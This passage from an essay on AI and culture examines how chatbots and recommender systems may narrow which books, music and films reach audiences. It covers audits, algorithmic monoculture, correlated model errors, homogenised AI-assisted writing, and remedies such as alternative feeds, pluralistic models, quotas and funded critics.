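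She could learn nothing from the 300 answers on her own, but if she joined 499 other novelists from small presses, the group could learn a great deal from them. Together they wrote 5 per cent of the 10,000 novels, so an equal share of the 3,000 places in those answers would be 150. If the chatbot named them only three times, chance could not explain the shortfall.

They would not yet prove unfairness. Equal shares are a poor standard, because some of the novels may be bad and readers may reasonably want books that other people have discussed. A better audit would match each small-press novel with one from a large publisher that had similar reviews and sales, and compare how often the chatbot named them. It could also swap the publishers' names in a list of descriptions and ask the chatbot to choose. If the chatbot named the matched novels at different rates but swapping the publishers' names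 didn't change its choices, the likely cause would be how much text about each book the model had learned from or could find. OpenAI could address this, for example by having the chatbot search library catalogues and small review publications as well as popular websites.

An audit can be done without a complaint, and it can find a pattern that none of the writers had noticed. But the company doesn't have to act on the findings unless a rule requires it. The writers can demand an answer through a collective complaint if they can name a duty that the company has broken. In the EU, a writers' association could tell the authorities that OpenAI had failed to assess how its service affects authors who publish with small presses or write in less widely spoken languages. An audit would strengthen the complaint, and if the association didn't have one, the regulator might have to order it.

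The writers would have a weaker case in the United States. A novelist who has never used the chatbot hasn't agreed to its terms, so an arbitration clause like Spotify's should not stop her from suing. But she also has no contract to enforce and no purchase to complain about, and the First Amendment may protect the chatbot's choice of books. Her best hope would probably be public embarrassment, as it was for the women VIDA counted.

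Even a successful complaint might not help the novelist in Ghent. The company could double the share of small-press fiction in its answers and still never name her, and she would have no more right to be named than Golding had to be reviewed. A critic who read her book could make a public case for it. An audit wouldn't do that, because it can show that a group of writers is missing without anyone reading their work.

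## Does shared AI narrow culture, and can plurality be restored?

If one chatbot never mentions the novelist in Ghent, another chatbot, a bookseller or a critic still might. How likely that is depends on whether they make different mistakes.

Suppose ten editors consider a good novel, and each has an 80 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If all ten instead use one screening model with the same 80 per cent chance of error, the chance that all ten reject it rises to 80 per cent. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems, so that their errors coincide.

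If five of the ten used one model and the other five used a second, independent one, the novel would still fail 64 per cent of the time. With five independent models, it would fail 33 per cent of the time.

### A better tool and a worse result

A publisher might accept this risk if the shared model judged better than its own staff. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared ranking and still make worse choices overall than if neither had adopted it.

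Their model concerns hiring, but it applies equally well to novels. Two publishers choose among three novels, of which only the best is worth having, and a coin toss decides who picks first. Each publisher takes the highest novel still available on its ranking, which may contain errors. Suppose each pair of novels in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 if the publisher's own readers produce it, and by 0.46 if the shared tool does. The readers then put the best novel first 57 per cent of the time, and the tool 60 per cent. A publisher's chance of getting that novel depends on whether each firm uses its own readers or the tool.

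| | Rival uses its own readers | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher uses its own readers | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Publisher uses the tool | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Each publisher does better with the tool whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.7 per cent chance, down from 44.2 per cent before the tool existed. The second publisher now gets the tool's second choice, whereas its own readers would have brought a fresh opinion to the remaining novels. A novel the tool ranks last has no other chance of being picked.

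The loss here is small, and it disappears if the tool is much better than the readers. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4 per cent of the total quality, and under another standard formula for ranking errors, sharing a tool makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. A small loss is hard to notice, though, and publishers seldom learn about good books that nobody published.

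### Places and pass marks

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) identify a weakness in the usual argument about hiring that also applies to the ten-editor example. The example assumes that each editor accepts every novel above a fixed mark. Given 100 good novels, ten independent editors would then make offers for about 89, while ten editors sharing a model would make offers for only 20. But publishers have limited places. If each of the ten can publish two novels, twenty are published either way, because once one publisher has taken the model's favourites, the next moves down the list. Sharing a model changes which novels miss out, but Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to think that it shuts out more people or makes the exclusion of a whole social group more likely.

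This reply works where places are limited, as on a publisher's list or a playlist. It fails for AI detectors, which apply a pass mark instead of filling a fixed number of places. If every distributor used the same detector, they would all refuse any song it wrongly flagged, and none would later accept the song to fill an empty place. Monoculture is therefore more dangerous when gatekeepers check where works came from than when they compete for the best ones.

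Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared system could pool many opinions. In their simulations, a single system that averaged every firm's estimates of 1,000 job candidates chose slightly better people than the firms did separately. The simulations give each candidate one true value and treat disagreement as error. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this is an idealisation, and it is a much bigger one for novels. If nine readers give a strange novel 3 out of 10 and one gives it 10, it averages 3.7 and loses to a dull novel that everybody gives 6. If those readers were ten separate publishers, one would have loved the strange novel. Averaging would therefore flatten taste, but a pooled system that ranked books by their highest score would still find that novel.

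They find the objection about exploration most compelling. They simulated 1,000 people choosing one after another between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever had done better so far. The group failed more often to learn which option was better when everyone drew on one shared record than when it was split into several groups with separate records. In the same way, an unlucky start can stop a good song from succeeding on one service, so the song needs another service where listeners haven't heard that it flopped.

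### Many models, similar mistakes

Publishers could try to avoid monoculture by buying their tools from different companies, but this helps only to the extent that the models differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

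Part of the similarity may come from post-training, the later training on sample answers and people's ratings. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested ten model families on job applications and found that post-training made them agree more about who was qualified and raised the share of applicants whom every model rejected.

These results apply only loosely to taste, because novels, unlike forecasts, have no right answers. The film experiment, in which all eight models leaned towards critics' favourites, is more relevant. So is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which gave 25 models open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models.

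Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that eight means little without a comparison. The figure would be one if each model had its own distinct range of answers, and about 22 if nobody could tell the models apart. The researchers also repeated the best-known test, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers, which is heavy concentration, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

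Nobody in this dispute has measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a crowd of human writers might do so nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants but left it out of their comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of the supposedly human answers. A human baseline may get harder to collect every year. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* by comparing models only with other models. In their preliminary analysis of three years of releases, the answers became less varied over time.

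### Better stories, closer together

Some experiments compare people who write with AI help to people who write without it. In the best-known one, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did.

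Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether the narrowing depends on when people use AI. People wrote metaphors in English and explained them. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions for the metaphor, and some thought of their own metaphor and had AI help only with the explanation. Software turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated how close it was to the middle of its group. Greater closeness means less variety within the group.

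| Writers | No AI | AI helps explain | AI supplies ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.457 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.451 |

The narrowing came almost entirely from AI ideas. Non-native speakers' work had been more varied than native speakers', but it lost most of that extra variety when they used AI ideas. When the researchers analysed the explanations along with the metaphors, however, the AI-polished group's work had also become more similar. These writers kept their own ideas but began to express them in a common style, which would matter more in a novel than in an explanation. Raters generally gave higher marks to writers who used AI ideas, so each writer has a reason to use them, even though this makes the group's work less varied.

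The overall effect also depends on how many people use the tool. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) calculate the variety of the whole collection as (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M. Here x is the share of writers who use AI, H is the average difference between two stories by people working alone, A is the same average for two AI-assisted stories, and M is the average for one of each.

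Suppose the average difference between two stories is 0.6 when neither writer used AI, 0.4 when both did, and 0.7 when only one did. AI-assisted stories are then fairly similar to each other but unlike the rest. If a quarter of writers use AI, overall variety rises from 0.6 to 0.625, because the AI has in effect added one new voice. If half use it, variety returns to 0.6, and if everyone does, it falls to 0.4. An early survey could therefore find that AI had enriched culture and a later one could find the reverse, even if the tool had not changed. In an experiment with short stories and imaginative scientific hypotheses, variety generally declined as more people used AI, while average quality rose. Variety fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer.

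Some results show no narrowing. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) gave writers AI ideas written from deliberately varied points of view. Writers who received one such idea produced a more varied set of stories than writers without AI. The study was smaller than Doshi and Hauser's, and the paper presents the result as a proof of concept.

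The evidence on images is mixed. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) summarises research which found that artists on one platform who took up image generators made more novel work than before, while the average novelty of pictures across the platform fell. A later study of the same platform found that AI users still added more novel work in total because they produced so much more. Suppose artists used to upload 100 pictures, 10 of them novel, and now upload 200, 14 of them novel. There are four more novel pictures, but a curator now has to look at about 14 pictures, on average, to find a novel one, instead of 10.

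Readers of genre fiction face the same problem on Amazon. Ginsburg and Dhillon (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI-text detector on 14,419 self-published books sold between 2023 and 2026. Books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, but they held a growing number of the top sales ranks. Among the bestsellers, they also reused distinctive language from existing books more than books without AI text did. The figures depend on the detector's accuracy, and genre fiction has always borrowed freely, but this evidence comes from a real market rather than a twenty-minute writing task.

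### One reader's variety and everybody's

Recommender systems can broaden each person's taste while narrowing the public's as a whole. Suppose 100 readers each read ten books in a single favourite genre, and no two read the same book, so together they read 1,000 books. A recommender then leads all of them to read the same ten of those books, each from a different genre. Every reader now reads more widely, but 990 of the books no longer have a reader.

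*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found a milder version of this with simulated shoppers. As they relied more on recommendations, each shopper's purchases became more varied, but with most of the recommendation systems, variety across all shoppers fell, by as much as 28 per cent. With one system, the fall was only temporary. The benefit to individuals also varies. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), recommendations clearly broadened people's listening in simulations based on data from the music site Last.fm, but had only mild and uneven effects on Amazon purchases.

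By contrast, David Holtz and colleagues reported in 2020 that personalised podcast recommendations in a field experiment on Spotify made each listener's choices about 12 per cent less varied but the choices of all listeners together about 6 per cent more varied. This happened because people settled into different niches.

The largest experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), followed 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in 2025. Some kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the others received every improvement engineers made in that time. The improvements moved viewing away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles and towards moderately popular ones. Concentration fell by 5.7 per cent in the recommendations and by 1.2 per cent in what people played. The least popular half of the catalogue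 gained almost nothing, because the system had too little data about who might like those titles.

All the authors worked for Netflix, which would naturally prefer this result. But the experiment is far bigger than anything an outsider could run, and it is good evidence against the claim that better recommenders must favour blockbusters. It compares a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it does not show how either compares with a video shop or a television schedule. Unknown directors, who most need to be discovered, benefit least from the improvement because they start in the bottom half of the catalogue.

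### Choosing another feed

The most direct remedy is to let people choose who ranks things for them. On the social network Bluesky, users can already subscribe to feeds that other people have built. A music service could likewise let a jazz magazine or a radio station in Nairobi rank its catalogue for anyone who asked, so a song the service itself ranked low might still reach listeners through someone else's ranking.

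Most people would probably keep the default. Netflix subscribers can search for any title, but about 80 per cent of viewing starts from the service's recommendations, according to Aridor and colleagues. This limits the remedy, but it could still help if only a few people switched. If 3 per cent of 100 million listeners chose other feeds, those feeds would reach three million people, enough to support many musicians. The group exhibitions that helped to end the Salon's monopoly drew far smaller crowds.

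A more serious difficulty is that the feeds may not be independent. Suppose ten feeds each pass over a good song with probability 0.8, independently, but all choose from the results of one shared search, which misses the song half the time. The chance that no feed plays it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.11, or about 55 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if every feed ran its own search. Feeds built on the same language model could also miss the same songs. A rule that opens platforms to outside feeds should therefore let them search the entire catalogue, including tracks the platform has stopped recommending.

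### A measure of shared experience

Public broadcasters, unlike commercial services, are supposed to give a whole society some culture in common. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) turned this aim into a measure that engineers can calculate. Human editors first choose categories of work that deserve more attention, such as films by women or music from outside the West. A user's familiarity with a category is the share of its works that she is likely to come across in her recommendations. To calculate commonality, the researchers multiply all users' familiarity scores together, and they interpret the result as the chance that every user becomes familiar with the category.

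If a service with three users shows each of them two of the four films in a category, everyone's familiarity is 0.5, and commonality is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If it shows all four films to one user, two to another and none to the third, average familiarity is still 0.5, but commonality is 1 × 0.5 × 0, or zero. The two cases would score the same on a conventional average. The full measure also depends on each film's position on the page. If half the people who see each item go on to the next, only a quarter reach the third, so a film in third place adds a quarter as much familiarity as a film in first.

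Because the measure multiplies across users, one user who sees nothing from the category reduces the result to zero. With a million users, even a good score is tiny, so Ferraro and colleagues compare logarithms instead. They tested the measure on data about films, music and books, and found that it captured something that measures of accuracy, variety and fairness did not. Those tests used recorded data, so they do not show whether people would watch what the editors picked.

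Commonality also works against the kind of plurality that helps an unusual novelist. A service can score well on it by showing everybody the same list, as long as the editors chose a varied one. The public then sees a wider range of work, but fewer people choose it. Ferraro and colleagues want the editors to answer to a knowledgeable community, which would help because its members will disagree. A public-service recommender is safest as one gatekeeper among several, competing with commercial feeds that make different mistakes.

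### Models with more than one taste

Developers could also try to make a single model represent several standards of taste. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. If asked which of two films is better, the model could present several reasonable views, answer from a point of view the user names, or choose each film as often as a particular population would.

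The second way looks the most practical, because models can already apply more than one standard. Their film rankings changed a lot when the question was about a general audience. Changing the instructions can also make the output more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, among the answers the researchers could classify. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

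Imitating a population is harder. Dong and Yakura built an AI persona for every writer in their experiment, using the person's age, education, first language and other details. The most varied set of personas had only 75 per cent of the variety of the people who wrote without AI, and every simulated group was less varied than every human group. Increasing the randomness added variety up to a point, but then one model began to produce gibberish. A panel of simulated critics would probably agree too much as well, so a publisher that consulted ten of them would get closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

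Communities can train their own models instead of prompting a company's model to take on a role. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops, mostly for artists in India, where participants trained small additions to an image generator on pictures they had collected. When prompted for a Mughal miniature, the standard models tended to produce a generic royal court, while one miniature from the workshops showed women riding a bicycle. The main evidence is the participants' reactions, and the additions still ran on top of a commercial model whose training data no one at the workshops could inspect.

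Using several quite different models would be a better safeguard than asking one model to be broad-minded, and Nguyen and colleagues found that a mixture preserved more variety. But *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) warns that writers who use different models may still produce similar work. *Monocultural Biases* suggests that developers vary their post-training data and methods, since some of the similarity seems to arise at that stage. Each company would bear the burden of being different, though, while artists and audiences would get most of the benefit.

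### Laws that reserve a place

Governments can require services to carry or promote particular kinds of work. Since its revision in 2018, the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has required on-demand video services to make European works at least 30 per cent of their catalogues and to give those works prominence. Countries exempt services with few viewers or little revenue, and the rule does not cover music. A service with 1,000 titles could meet the quota with 300 old films that nobody sees. The prominence duty is meant to prevent this, but the directive does not say how much prominence is enough. The European Commission must evaluate the directive by 19 December 2026.

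Canada's Online Streaming Act (2023) covers music as well as video, and lets the broadcasting regulator set conditions on how services present Canadian work. The regulator can require a result but may not order a service to use a particular algorithm, so the company's engineers choose the method. This seems a sensible division of labour. In 2024 the regulator told large streaming services to pay 5 per cent of their Canadian revenue into funds for local content and news. Several foreign companies challenged the order, and that December a court suspended some of the payments until it could hear the case. Quebec passed a law in 2025 to make French-language culture easier to find on streaming services, and left the required proportions to later regulations.

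A large change in what people are shown may produce a much smaller change in what they choose. In the Netflix experiment, concentration fell nearly five times as much in the recommendations as in the plays, even though engineers had designed the new recommendations to suit each viewer. A quota that ignored viewers' tastes would presumably change viewing even less. A regulator that counts only the titles on the home page could therefore report success even if viewing hadn't changed. It would do better to ask for figures on what people were shown, what they started and what they finished.

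Critics of quotas also say that they entrench official taste, but the rules discussed here mostly go by a work's origin or language, so no civil servant has to decide whether a film is good. Someone still has to decide what counts as Canadian, and the results can be absurd. In the early 1990s the songs on Bryan Adams's album *Waking Up the Neighbours* failed the Canadian radio test because he had written them with a non-Canadian producer. Quotas by nationality can also miss the artists who most need help, because a service can fill its Canadian share with established stars. A regulator that wants to help newcomers has to write that into the rule.

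More ambitious schemes give officials more to decide. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lot, set minimum levels of diversity for cultural AI systems. Their decisions would bind regulators, and new kinds of cultural AI would need permission before release. An assembly would be less likely than a ministry to share one class's tastes. But a body that can keep a new medium off the market has more power than any jury in this history had, and Sahoo offers no evidence on how an assembly would use it. The emperor took a smaller risk when he set up the Salon des Refusés, because he was only adding a second exhibition.

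### Paying people to read

The last remedy is to pay human critics and curators, which governments, foundations or a levy on streaming services could fund. Critics can write about books that have no ratings and few sales, and their reviews would give language models new material to learn from. In Dong and Yakura's study, metaphors became less varied mainly when AI supplied the ideas, which suggests, by analogy, that critics should form an opinion before asking a chatbot for help.

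There is no good evidence yet on how much a subsidy of this kind would widen what people read. Most readers may ignore the critics, and funders may expect favorable treatment in return for their money. Having several funders with different interests would reduce the risk of favoritism, as would fixed terms that nobody can cut short over an unwelcome review.

A few critics can be enough. In the ten-editor example, the good novel went unpublished 80 per cent of the time when the editors shared a model. Adding one editor who reads independently, and is just as likely to be wrong, would lower that to 64 per cent, and adding three would lower it to 41 per cent. These editors would have to read the book themselves, because relying on the shared model's summary would leave the figure close to 80 per cent.
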